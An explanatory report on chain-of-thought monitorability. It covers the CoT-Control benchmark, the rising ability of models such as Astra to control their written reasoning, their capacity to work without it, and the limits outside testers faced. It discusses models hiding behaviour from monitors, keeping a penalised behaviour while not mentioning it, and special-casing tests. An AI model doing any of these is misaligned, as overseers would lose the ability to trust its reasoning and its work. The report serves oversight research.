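A model that can change its reasoning text and still do the task can more easily satisfy a penalty by keeping the behaviour but not mentioning it. Developers can test for this ability without knowing anything about the model's training. The main test is CoT-Control, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the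 instruction.

Models at that time were very bad at this. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also ran an automated search for prompts that would produce more control, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

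Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model trained on mathematics, the control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Given these results, one might reasonably have expected further training to keep control low.

Astra reversed that pattern. Its control rose during reinforcement learning, and by release it was far higher than that of earlier OpenAI models on reasoning of similar length. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute found in its own test that Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's figures were lower, at 60.9% and 16.1%, but Astra was well ahead in both sets of results. Figures from different tests are not interchangeable because control depends heavily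 on the length of the reasoning.

Two of OpenAI's examples show Astra controlling its written reasoning in different ways. In one, it alternated capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation, but a reader could still follow the steps. In the other, OpenAI told it to think about something other than the trivia question it had to answer. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A monitor would have learned nothing from that reasoning, but the question needed little more than recall. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text.

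How much a model can do without written reasoning therefore matters as much as its control over what it writes. The UK testers estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes with 50% reliability. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If special-casing a set of tests is no harder than these problems, Astra could do it without any written reasoning, and a penalty on mentions would have little to penalise.

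A model's ability to control its reasoning on request is only a proxy for whether it hides anything there. A model that can hide something may never do so, and one that fails every instruction to reason in lowercase may still habitually leave out something that influenced its answer. The UK testers did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and they drew no conclusion about its overall monitorability.

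OpenAI is still investigating why control rose. It is confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise, and it found that control increased along with models' ability to work without written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found that training on text generated by models can also increase control. This matters for released models because developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. Redwood Research's reviewer warns that a model could inherit unrevealing reasoning in this way even if no grader ever read its own chain of thought, so a training record showing no such grading would not rule this out.

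Results for one model are a poor substitute for testing the next. Between March and September 2026, the best score OpenAI reported for control went from 15.4% to over 60% on moderately long reasoning, and the effect of reinforcement learning changed direction. Without retesting, a monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed more on Astra. The developer should repeat the tests on the finished model, at each level of reasoning effort that users can choose, and keep the previous model available to run on the same tasks.

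Outside testers may not be able to do all of this. Apollo Research had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. The UK testers examined some of Astra's raw reasoning, but found that the user interface did not always provide summaries of it. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Someone who depends on those summaries may see no remark only because the service did not show it, so the model's actions are better evidence.
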